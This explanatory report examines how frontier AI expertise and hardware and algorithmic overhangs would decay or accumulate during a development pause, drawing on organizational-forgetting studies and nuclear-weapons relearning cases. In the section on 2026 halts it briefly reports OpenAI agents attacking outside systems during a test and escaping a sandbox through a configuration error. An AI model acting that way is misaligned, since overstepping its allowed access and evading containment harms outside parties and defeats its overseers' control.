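# How quickly frontier AI capability would decay or regrow during a development pause

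## What would a pause stop, and what would carry on?

A development pause is a period in which governments forbid, or companies voluntarily stop, building AI systems more capable than the best existing ones. Proposals range from a halt of a few weeks at one company to an international ban that could last decades. During a long pause, the people and organizations that build frontier models (the most capable models of their day) would get out of practice, and some would leave the field. Meanwhile, chip factories and researchers might continue to produce hardware and ideas that nobody is allowed to use at full scale. What happens when building resumes depends on how quickly expertise has been lost and how quickly hardware and ideas have accumulated.

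"AI capability" covers two things here, and a pause affects them very differently. The first is the capability level, meaning what the best existing models can do. It depends on their weights, the numbers that are adjusted in training and determine how a model behaves. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a modern model has hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. They are stored as a very large file that does not wear out, and anyone who holds the file can copy it. A model stored in 2026 and switched on again in 2031 would write code as well as before, though it would know nothing of the years between.

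Development capacity is the ability of people, organizations and equipment to build better models than today's. It depends on engineers who stay in the field, teams that know how to work together, working data centers, and investors who keep funding the work. All of these can be lost over time. A company could keep all its weight files but lose the team that produced them, and go on selling the same model for years with no clear idea of how to make the next one.

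It is becoming harder to separate what a pause would stop from what would carry on, because models now do part of the work of building their successors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Storing the weights through a pause would also preserve the models' ability to do this work, an option that older industries lacked when they stopped producing something.

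### Know-how, overhangs and effective compute

Part of development capacity is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and have not written down, or cannot fully write down. An engineer who has watched many training runs may see a small wobble in the error curve, suspect that the run is about to fail, and know which setting to change, without being able to state a rule for it. Documents and code easily survive a pause, but tacit knowledge lasts only as long as the people who have it keep using it or pass it on.

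Hardware overhang is computing power that builds up while a pause prohibits its use for frontier training, and that developers could use as soon as the pause ends. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled during a two-year pause, a company that kept the same share of that stock could use twice as many chips for its first training run after the pause as for its last one before it.

Algorithmic overhang also builds up during a pause, as researchers find better methods that no one applies at full scale. Suppose a university group shows, on small models, that a new training method reaches the usual result with half the computation. The group can publish the finding during the pause, and developers can use it in their first large run afterwards.

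The two overhangs multiply because effective compute is physical computing power times the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Twice the chips and a method twice as efficient give four times the effective compute. This determines the largest run that the equipment and methods would permit, but not whether anybody still knows how to do it, so an estimate of the overhang is not enough to predict what follows a pause.

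### Four kinds of pause

How much accumulates and how much decays depends first on what the pause forbids. The mildest kind caps the size of training runs, which regulators can measure in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under a cap alone, companies still serve their customers, train smaller models and test new methods on them, and factories still make chips. Skills stay fairly fresh, except those used only in the largest runs. The weakness of a cap is that it doesn't stop training from becoming more efficient. Scher and colleagues point out that models trained at a given scale become more capable rapidly over time, so a fixed limit permits better and better models.

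A second kind of pause restricts how companies use their chips. The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes AI forecasts and policy scenarios, proposes it as a stopgap that the US government could impose with almost no preparation. Companies would have to use all their computing power for inference (running finished models) for outside customers, and any chips that customers did not need would stand idle. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* lists two ways progress could continue: companies might generate training data before the pause and save it for later, and their engineers would keep finding ways to make inference more efficient. A company could also get around such a rule by having a customer produce training data and send it back, so under the group's broader scheme of inference quotas, companies would agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data.

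Under this rule, revenue would keep coming in and the data centers would stay staffed and maintained, but the people who train models would have no machines to train on.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, dated November 2025, is a third and stricter kind, which also covers algorithm research. They wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which sees artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) as a threat to human survival. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is low by industry standards. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24.

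Enforcement would depend on controlling chips. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility (the H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025). This limit fits the limits on training reasonably well. Even at a generous 10^15 useful operations a second each, 16 chips would need about a week to reach the lower training threshold and about two years to reach the upper one. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips, the coalition would track new ones, and inspectors in the data centers would check whether chips were running old models or training new ones.

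The research restrictions are meant to address the weakness of a plain cap. The coalition would ban work on algorithms that advances toward superintelligence and work that would make the agreement harder to verify. It would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to find violations. People could keep using today's models. The drafters expect the halt to last until developers can build superintelligence safely, potentially for decades. In that time, most of today's frontier engineers could change careers or retire.

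Harsher pauses would restrict the hardware supply or delete model weights. AI Futures Project thinks that an international pause agreed without preparation might require each country to temporarily shut down the large majority of its AI chips, and its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* provides for destroying computing power if a deal collapses. Closing the chip factories would stop the hardware overhang from growing, but it would also let chipmaking skills lapse. Deleting weights is the only measure that would directly lower the capability level. MIRI's draft and the inference rule both leave existing models in service.

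| Kind of pause | What it leaves running | Likely effect on the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on large training runs | Customer service, small training runs, algorithm research, chip production | Both overhangs grow; only practice at the largest scale lapses |
| All computing power must serve customers | Customer service, work on cheaper inference, research on paper, chip production | Hardware overhang grows; training skills go unused |
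| Ban that also covers algorithm research | Customer service, small or monitored training runs, tracked chip production | Hardware overhang grows, algorithmic overhang much less; research teams break up |
| Halt that also covers chip production or deletes weights | Without new chips: old models on aging chips. Without weights: people, equipment and written records | Little or no hardware overhang; chipmaking skills lapse, or developers must first rebuild the old models |

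### Pacing and pausing in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted society to have the option of buying time, but did not call for a pause itself.

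The AI Futures Project published its proposals about a week later, and most of them are slowdowns too. One would reserve 70% of each company's computing power for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Another would let companies use a model in their research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Training teams would keep working under either rule, so lost skill would be a much smaller problem than under a full stop.

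In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued for pacing AI development, which Amodei wrote "does not mean halting model training". He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. And in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems during a test, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. He thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

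Karpf (2026) recounts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favorably. Karpf welcomed the argument against a commercial race but objected to the person making it, because Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public, and because he doubted that the industry should police itself.

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published at the end of November, called for legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and powers to pace the frontier. Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe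 otherwise.

The AI Futures Project answered the next day with *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), which argues that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, use the time to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume only if China seems determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the race allows. Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long safety work will take. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China could cover, whereas Amodei thinks that careful developers can do it while they continue to build. Neither essay's argument depends on what a pause would do to the industry's skills, although a pause of many years would test those skills far more than a one-year pause.

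### The halts so far

Companies have also made some short stops themselves. OpenAI announced the first on August 18, 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, citing the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might cross the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. It had already paused some testing of Astra earlier that month, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), and it now said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that model testing stopped for two weeks and that some of the largest planned training runs were still on hold on the day of the announcement. Reuters asked when the wider slowdown had begun, but OpenAI did not answer, so its length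 is unclear.

A second halt followed within weeks. Kahn (2026) reported on September 26, in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, that OpenAI said its agents had again escaped a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. One of its research models had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The halt lasted 11 days and ended on October 1, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

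Anthropic's pause is the longest with a stated length. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the time will go mainly to protecting the weights against theft and to improving the model's alignment, that is, how well its behavior fits human values and intent. ABC News reported that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if safety progress by January falls short. The announcement alone does not settle a question raised by a commenter on the post, whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and would spend the gap on later training stages, as it might have done anyway.

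Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the six-week delay will push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because research and development continue throughout, though he suspects his group's model puts the figure slightly too low. He rates another of Anthropic's experiments higher, a 14-day wait before a new model may help with AI research. If that wait were kept up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of such research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These estimates come from one group's forecasting model and are very uncertain, but they suggest that the length of a halt is a poor guide to its effect unless one also knows which activities stopped.

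The halts provide almost no evidence about whether skills fade, because a team that stops for 11 days, or spends six weeks on security, does not forget how to train a model. Evidence about longer interruptions has to come from other industries.

### Two opposed fears

One fear is that a long pause would wreck an industry that would be hard to restart. Frontier development depends on fairly few experienced people and on very large sums from investors who expect growth. If the work became illegal for five years, those people would take other jobs and the investors would put their money elsewhere. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets and would mean forgoing beneficial AI capabilities. If know-how also decayed, society would still lack those capabilities for some time after the ban ended.

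The other fear is that AI capability could jump suddenly when a pause ends. AI Futures Project describes computing power that an international agreement keeps out of capability work as "dry tinder", which could lead to a very fast takeoff once the agreement dissolves. On this view, the danger grows as the pause continues, and it is greatest if the agreement collapses without warning and every party rushes to use this computing power for capability work.

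People who worry about lost skill tend to imagine a pause in which laboratories lose their staff, while people who worry about rapid growth afterward tend to imagine one in which laboratories stay intact and chips accumulate. Whether lost skill counts as damage depends on the purpose of the pause, since a government that wanted a slow and careful restart might welcome some of it. Both fears can also come true. After a long ban on training and research with the chip factories still running, developers might need a year or more to rebuild working teams, and then carry out a first training run far larger than any those teams had handled.

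## How fast do organizations forget when they stop producing?

Economists have measured forgetting in shipyards, aircraft plants and service companies, mostly by tracking how costs changed as output rose and fell. They start from the learning curve. In 1936 the aircraft engineer T. P. Wright reported that the labor, materials and overhead needed to build an airplane declined as a factory made more of them. The usual figure for aircraft is a 20 percent saving with each doubling of total output. *Profit from the Learning Curve* (Hirschmann, 1964) explains that the eighth plane costs 80 percent as much as the fourth, and the hundredth 80 percent as much as the fiftieth.

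Unit cost equals A × E^(−b), where A is a constant, E is experience (the number of units built so far) and b sets the steepness of the curve. A saving of 20 percent per doubling corresponds to b = 0.32. The formula doesn't explain why costs fall, and *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* (Thompson 2012) points out that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve. Better machines or longer production runs can also lower costs as output grows, which later made forgetting harder to measure.

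### Adding a retention rate

The simple curve gives a plane built 20 years ago the same weight as one finished last month. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple dropped that assumption in a 1990 study of wartime shipyards. In their version, experience follows the rule

E(t) = λE(t−1) + q(t−1),

where q is a month's output and λ is the monthly retention rate, the share of accumulated experience that is still useful a month later. If λ is 1, nothing fades and the old learning curve returns. If λ is below 1, a factory with steady output eventually stops improving, because each month's new experience only replaces what has faded. Its experience levels off at q/(1−λ), which is 20 months' worth of output when λ is 0.95 and only four months' worth when λ is 0.75.

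Suppose such a factory closes for 12 months. If λ is 0.75, about 3 percent of its experience remains (0.75 to the twelfth power), compared with about 54 percent if λ is 0.95. If costs fall 20 percent per doubling of experience, the first unit after reopening costs about 3.0 times as much as the last one before the closure when λ is 0.75, and about 1.2 times as much when λ is 0.95.

The same rule gives a rebuild time, the time the factory takes to regain its old ability. If output returns at once to its former rate, unit cost comes within 10 percent of the old level after about five months when λ is 0.75, and after about 11 months when λ is 0.95. The factory with the lower λ recovers sooner because its performance depended only on the last few months of work, which a few months of production can replace. Both figures are probably too optimistic, since a factory with a new workforce can rarely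 return to full output on its first day.

### Ships, airliners, pizzas and ambulances

During the Second World War, American shipyards mass-produced cheap cargo vessels called Liberty ships. In 1965, the economist Leonard Rapping concluded that learning explained the yards' rising output per man-hour. Argote, Beckman and Epple found that this learning faded at 15 to 25 percent a month, according to a 2025 book by the physicist César Hidalgo, quoted in the essay *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*. Surprisingly, they found no evidence that hiring and firing contributed to the loss, even though departing workers are the most obvious way for a shipyard to lose know-how.

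Peter Thompson re-examined the same yards using records from the National Archives in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007). He controlled for changes in the mix of ships, tried other forms of the learning curve and looked at labor turnover. He found much slower forgetting than earlier studies had reported, and wrote that it "may well be zero". Hidalgo puts Thompson's estimate at 3 to 6 percent a month and concludes that an idle yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is right for 6 percent, but at 3 percent the yard would still have about 70 percent of its knowledge after a year.

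More detailed data exist for the L-1011 TriStar airliner. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984, and yearly output ranged from 4 planes to 42 because the market was so unsteady. *Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) analyzes the company's direct labor hours for nearly every plane. The hours per plane fell along an ordinary learning curve to 226,000 for the 112th, about a sixth of what the first had taken. They then rose, which a learning curve without forgetting cannot explain, and were still rising when output recovered at the end of the 1970s.

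Adding a retention rate explained more than three quarters of the variation that the simple curve could not. Benkard estimated λ at 0.952, or 0.960 after allowing for the L-1011-500, a new version with a shorter fuselage that arrived at about the time costs were rising and pushed them up further. A rate of 0.960 leaves 61 percent of experience after a year. His learning curve was also steeper than Wright's, with labor falling by about 35 percent for each doubling of retained experience. With these figures, a 12-month stop would raise the labor needed per plane by about 36 percent.

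Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, economists who had worked on costs at the rival manufacturer McDonnell Douglas, had a different explanation for the upturn. With Morris Kleiner of the University of Minnesota, they compared costs before and after strikes on the L-1011 and on McDonnell Douglas's MD-80, as Clement (2011) reports in *Is forgetting a problem?* Costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal. The three then built a model that included strikes, parts shortages and grounded aircraft. They included grounded aircraft because airlines sometimes want a manufacturer to repair planes already in service with parts from unfinished ones. The model closely matched the MD-80's costs without any organizational forgetting, and it gave forgetting a much smaller role in the L-1011's costs.

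Their case is stronger for the MD-80 than for the L-1011, because they had no figures on Lockheed's parts shortages and used a substitute measure. A strike is also a mild test of forgetting. Supervisors and managers took over on the production line, so the company still had people practicing the work. Benkard had already tested the 1977 Lockheed strike as an explanation and found that it accounted for almost nothing.

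Service businesses seem to forget faster than aircraft makers. *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations* (Darr, Argote and Epple, 1995) followed 36 pizza stores in southwestern Pennsylvania, owned by 10 franchisees, weekly for a year and a half. Unit costs fell as the stores gained experience, but what they learned depreciated rapidly. According to Benkard, their retention rate was much lower than the one he found at Lockheed.

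All these studies treat the organization as a single unit, so they cannot separate the experience lost when workers forget from the experience lost when workers leave. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) separates the two using records of which paramedic answered each ambulance call for an injury in Mississippi. It measures performance by the time from dispatch to hospital, which averaged about 36 minutes across some 140,000 calls. Ambulance companies kept about 70 percent of their experience from one quarter to the next, or about 25 percent after a year. Paramedics who stayed kept 77 percent of theirs per quarter, but when someone left, the company kept only 37 percent of that person's. Turnover caused about 62 percent of the total loss.

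Yet experience had little effect on how quickly paramedics completed calls. A paramedic with 50 percent more experience finished a call about 40 seconds sooner. On David and Brachet's figures, a paramedic who had not worked for a year would have lost about three quarters of their earlier experience but would be only about 5 percent slower. A low retention rate does little harm if the learning curve is nearly flat, so we can't estimate the harm from a stoppage using λ alone.

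| Study | Organizations | Monthly retention rate | Experience left after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple | Liberty shipyards | 0.75 to 0.85 | 3 to 14% |
| Thompson | The same shipyards | 0.94 to 0.97, possibly 1 | 48 to 69%, possibly all |
| Benkard | Lockheed's L-1011 plants | 0.952 to 0.960 | 55 to 61% |
| David and Brachet | Ambulance companies | About 0.89 | About 24% |

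### Why the same shipyards gave such different answers

An equation that contains only output and labor hours can easily make something else look like forgetting. Suppose that a yard installs better cranes while it is speeding up production. If the equation leaves out the cranes, the improvement is attributed to experience with the most recent ships, and the yard appears to have learned very little from older ones. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 2001) shows that this concern is real, since estimates of learning in the yards changed when Thompson added new data on capital investment. The paper also shows that part of the apparent gain in productivity came at the expense of the ships' quality.

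Changes in the product can mislead in the same way. A yard that switches to an unfamiliar type of ship needs more hours to build it, and the extra hours look like lost skill if the equation counts all ships alike. Benkard's estimate of λ changed only slightly when he separated the two versions of the L-1011, but he could do this only because he knew each plane's version.

Turnover is harder to correct for. Researchers without records of individuals have usually added hiring and departure rates to their equations, but David and Brachet point out that these rates are the same whether a company replaces a veteran or a novice. In their own data, departures caused most of the forgetting, yet the departure rate had no clear effect once they allowed for differences between areas. This weakens the finding that turnover did not matter in the Liberty shipyards.

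Forgetting can't be detected in data from steady production. Benkard notes that the same data could fit either a 20 percent learning rate with no forgetting or a 25 percent learning rate with some. This may be why studies of military aircraft, which manufacturers usually build at an even pace, rarely found forgetting.

In both shipbuilding and aircraft manufacturing, better data have raised the estimated retention rate. For a manufacturer, a monthly rate of 0.95 or higher seems more believable than 0.75, and even 0.95 may be too low if Kleiner and his coauthors are right about the L-1011. But none of these organizations stopped completely. Lockheed built at least four planes even in its worst year, and the ambulances kept running. The 12-month figures therefore apply a rate measured during slowdowns to a complete stop, which the researchers did not observe. A complete stop could cause more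 forgetting, particularly if it closes a whole department, and the evidence on that comes from individual cases such as Fogbank, a nuclear warhead material that the United States had to relearn how to make.

### How knowledge gets lost

*Organizational Forgetting* (Argote, 2013) lists several ways organizations forget: people leave, records go missing, technologies become obsolete or stop working, and social networks decay. These processes happen at very different speeds.

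People can start leaving on the first day of a stoppage, or earlier if they see it coming. Layoffs are the extreme case, and Benkard notes that companies often can't rehire the same workers when production picks up. Lockheed also lost experience among workers who stayed. Its union contract let senior employees take junior employees' jobs during layoffs and required the company to fill openings from within. One vacancy could move as many as ten people into unfamiliar positions.

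Unused skills also begin to fade at once, but more gradually. In the research that David and Brachet review, the two most important influences are how much a person learned and how long ago. People lose speed sooner than accuracy, and they lose the most skill at tasks with a fixed sequence of steps. An engineer returning after a year might therefore still diagnose a problem correctly, but more slowly.

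When a team breaks up, it loses some ability that its members can't take with them. *Inside the Learning Curve* (Lapré 2011) describes studies of health care and software development in which groups that had worked together before performed better, partly because members trusted one another and knew who was best at which role. This knowledge begins to disappear when the first few people leave, and hiring them back into different groups would not restore it.

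Records and tools usually last for years, until someone clears out a building, cancels a storage contract or retires the software needed to open the files. But they are less useful without people who know how to use them. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* recounts how Moses Brown, a New England textile maker, owned a copy of an English spinning machine but could not start proper production until Samuel Slater, who had worked with such machines in England, came over and fixed the machine.

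A stoppage starts to affect suppliers when their existing orders run out. A supplier that sells only to the stopped industry may close within months, while one with other customers can stay in business almost indefinitely. Benkard's retention rate does not measure the loss of suppliers, because his labor counts leave out the L-1011's wings, tail and doors, which subcontractors made.

An employer can pay to slow some of these losses. Benkard suggests that a company may benefit financially from keeping workers it does not fully need, or from arranging in advance to rehire those it lays off. The retention rate is therefore partly a choice, which AI companies would face in a pause. A company that still had revenue from its existing models could afford to keep its training staff, but one that depended on new investment might not be able to.

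### Building the next model is not building another airplane

The nearest equivalent in AI to producing one more L-1011 is copying a weight file, which takes almost no experience. A development pause would instead interrupt the making of new and better models, and no retention rate in the table measures that directly. Benkard's figures on the L-1011-500 come closer to measuring it. Only about 70 percent of the experience gained on the earlier versions carried over to the L-1011-500, although Lockheed built them in the same plants and the main difference was a shorter fuselage. The first L-1011-500 took about 25 percent more labor than another plane of the old type would have.

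AI developers lose experience in this way each time they change their methods or move to new chips. That reduces the damage a pause could do, because some of what their staff forgot would have been out of date by the next model anyway. David and Brachet similarly argue that a company loses less when experienced people leave if its technology is changing quickly. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Organizational Forgetting* argues that forgetting can even help, because companies that want to transform themselves must often discard old knowledge that holds them back. The know-how at risk in a pause is the kind that stays useful from one model to the next, such as the ability to tell why a large training run is failing.

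AI developers may also forget more slowly than shipyards. Benkard explains that workers in aircraft and shipbuilding improve mainly by repeating their tasks, while engineers in semiconductors and chemicals improve the process itself through many small adjustments. When he wrote, researchers had documented forgetting only in ships, aircraft and service franchises, which all rely heavily on labor and individual skill and have fairly high turnover. He doubted that forgetting was important in every industry where learning takes place. Frontier training looks more like chipmaking, and many of its adjustments end up in code and settings that a company can store.

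Lapré describes a study of chip factories by Hatch and Mowery, which found that the share of working chips from a new process depended at first on the amount of engineering work, not the number of chips produced. If frontier AI is similar, engineers who could still run experiments on smaller models during a pause would keep much of their ability and perhaps add to it. They would lose that practice under a stricter pause that reserved all computing power for customers.

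Small experiments may not fully substitute for large training runs. Lapré reports that studies of bomber production and of a factory making tire cord (the reinforcing fabric in tires) both found that a plant's highest past output predicted its improvement better than its total output did. This may be because people learn most when they push a system past its previous limit and have to solve the problems that appear. Any cap on the size of training runs would prevent that, however many smaller runs it allowed.

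In the tire-cord study, projects that explained why a problem occurred and also tested a remedy on the production line reduced waste faster. Projects that produced an explanation without a working remedy slowed waste reduction, and many of them came from the company's central research department. Methods that researchers devised during a pause but could not try at full scale could cause similar trouble in the first large training run afterwards, even if they were sound in principle.

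A company that kept its teams together and let them experiment might plausibly retain 95 percent or more of its useful experience each month, although that is a guess from industries that differ from AI in important ways. If the teams broke up, the rate could be far lower. Under the formula, restarting would then take more working hours, but the next model would not necessarily be weaker. A developer whose staff need 20 percent more work to prepare a training run can hire more people or start a little later. If they need three times as much work, hiring may not help, because the new people would have to learn from the few who still know how to do it.

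## How long did it take to rebuild lost technology?

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that humanity could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons. Their essay, reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), distinguishes tacit knowledge from explicit knowledge, which people can write down, store and copy. The physics in textbooks will last unless society collapses, but tacit knowledge can die out. If building a bomb depends on tacit knowledge, after a long enough break, perhaps two generations, engineers could not build one from the surviving diagrams and instructions alone. They would have to reinvent it, and MacKenzie and Spinardi saw no reason in principle why that should be easier than the original invention.

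### Do bombs depend on unwritten skill?

The physicists who planned the Los Alamos laboratory in 1942 thought that designing a bomb would be simple once they had the uranium or plutonium. Their first plan called for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. MacKenzie and Spinardi explain that the physicists already knew most of the nuclear physics, and that much of the extra labor went into practical problems. The staff had to design a gun that could fire two pieces of uranium together fast enough and still fit in an aircraft. They also had to learn to mold plutonium and to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles.

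By the late 1980s, American designers had computer programs of up to a million lines. The designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed said that these programs left out major parts of the physics, and they considered a prediction pretty good if the explosion came within 25 percent of it. Knowing which results to trust took experience. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to learn the trade fully, and the country had only about 50 good designers. One designer tried and failed to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook. Even experienced teams relied heavily on trial and error. According to *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons* (Buffett 2013), the United States averaged six test explosions for each new weapon model, and France reported needing as many as 22.

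MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that some of this testimony came from people who were fighting a ban on testing and had a reason to emphasize their own judgment. The designers were also working on very light, compact weapons, in which small errors matter much more than in bulkier designs.

For that reason the essay also looks at countries that tried to copy the first plutonium bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the bomb in 1945. The Soviet team still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken, and its leader said his staff had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments. Britain had sent more than 20 scientists to Los Alamos, and after the war they compiled a manual from memory. None of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode. The British changed the design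 twice, filled gaps in the explosive with adhesive tape, and took five years. France also took about five years and China about nine.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. They include the time each country spent building reactors and plants to produce plutonium, which even a team with perfect knowledge would have needed. The overseas programs in MacKenzie and Spinardi's comparison all seem to have succeeded with their first test, which is surprising if success depends on judgment that takes a decade to acquire. In the 1960s, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore tested whether a few physicists with no weapons experience could design a credible bomb from unclassified information. They designed one in about three years, although they never had to build it.

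Livermore had access to the diagrams and data from Los Alamos, but its first two test weapons, in 1953, failed badly. It had chosen to try a new kind of core instead of repeating a design that worked, so the failures are stronger evidence that new designs are risky than that existing ones are hard to copy.

Mackenzie and Spinardi conceded in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their argument, that people willing to take shortcuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. In 2007 Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, replied to their original essay with what he called a transactional view of tacit knowledge. On such a view, the skill lies partly in the dealings between groups that need one another, such as designers and factory workers, not only in the heads of a few dozen experts. The original essay contains some support for this. In the late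 1980s factories were sending Livermore's designers 150 to 200 reports a month, for each type of weapon, about parts with small flaws such as nicks and scratches, and the designers had to judge which flaws mattered. A pause that kept every designer but closed the factories would end those exchanges. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, similarly treats the weapons complex as one large system whose materials, skills and institutions would all have to unravel before disarmament became hard to reverse.

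The Soviet and British teams had never built a bomb before, so their experience shows how much work a newcomer has to repeat, even with the plans. To learn how much know-how an experienced industry loses, we need cases in which a country stopped making something and later tried to make it again.

### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material used in the W76, a warhead carried by American submarines. Outside experts think it is an aerogel (an ultralight solid) that sits between the two stages of a hydrogen bomb. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee stopped making it around 1990. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, decided to make it again so it could refurbish the W76.

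By then almost everyone who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left, and the agency had kept few records of the process. It had also dismantled the production plant, apart from a small pilot plant for test batches. These findings come from *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programs for Congress.

NNSA recognized the risk at the start. It planned to open a new plant in March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process, and to practice in the pilot plant until then. But the builders had no slack in their schedule and disagreed with the agency about which safety rules applied, and the new plant opened about a year late. Work at the pilot plant stopped after 2003 because the agency moved the money to other warheads. NNSA had also considered a substitute that was cheaper and easier to make, but dropped the idea in 2000 because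 it was confident it could make Fogbank again. After an earlier refurbishment, the agency had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

In March 2007 NNSA found problems in the final batches. They arose because the new process, which engineers had reconstructed from historical records, produced purer Fogbank than the old one, according to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which draws on a Los Alamos journal. The impurity was necessary for the warhead because it had subtly changed the structure of the original material, and a later production step depended on that change. Once the engineers understood this, they worked out how much of the impurity they needed and added it.

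The first refurbished W76 warhead came out in September 2008, a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to fix the Fogbank problems, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep an idle assembly plant and its technicians ready. That was about 2 percent of the program's estimated cost.

NNSA denied having lost the recipe for Fogbank and said that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the original, but admitted that retirements had made the work harder, in a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). Jeffrey Lewis, an expert on nuclear weapons, blamed bad management in *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP* (Lewis, 2009).

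The impurity is better evidence for NNSA's position than for the popular story. The original workers did not know that it mattered, so they could not have recorded it or told their successors. Their process worked because they kept doing the same thing, and any change of supplier or solvent could have exposed the problem even without a gap. The gap forced the engineers to change many things at once, after the people who might have noticed a difference had gone.

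The timing also suggests that relearning was not the main cause of delay. The new plant opened around early 2006, and NNSA was making good Fogbank by the spring of 2008, about the two years the agency had allowed. GAO notes that the plant's one-year delay matched the program's almost exactly.

### Plutonium pits

A pit is the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon. During the Cold War the United States could make more than a thousand a year. Production stopped in 1989, when the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado closed after federal agents raided it over environmental violations. In 1996 the government told Los Alamos to restore a limited capability. The laboratory made its first pit for the stockpile in 2007, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2023), and could then make up to 10 a year. It stopped in 2012, having made as many as the government then needed.

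The second restart has been harder because the target is much higher. Federal law requires the capacity to make at least 80 pits a year by 2030, and officials admitted in 2022 that they would miss that date. Los Alamos completed its first pit for the new W87-1 warhead in late 2024 (*NNSA ‘Diamond-Stamped’ First Plutonium Pit For W87-1 Warhead*, Defense Daily). In April 2026 the energy secretary told Congress that the laboratory had "just begun" production (Salem 2026, *EnergySec*). A second plant, in South Carolina, should be ready in September 2035 and will cost more than $22 billion (Liang 2026, *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount*). Los Alamos was asked in an internal memo from February 2026 to make 60 pits a year by the end of 2028.

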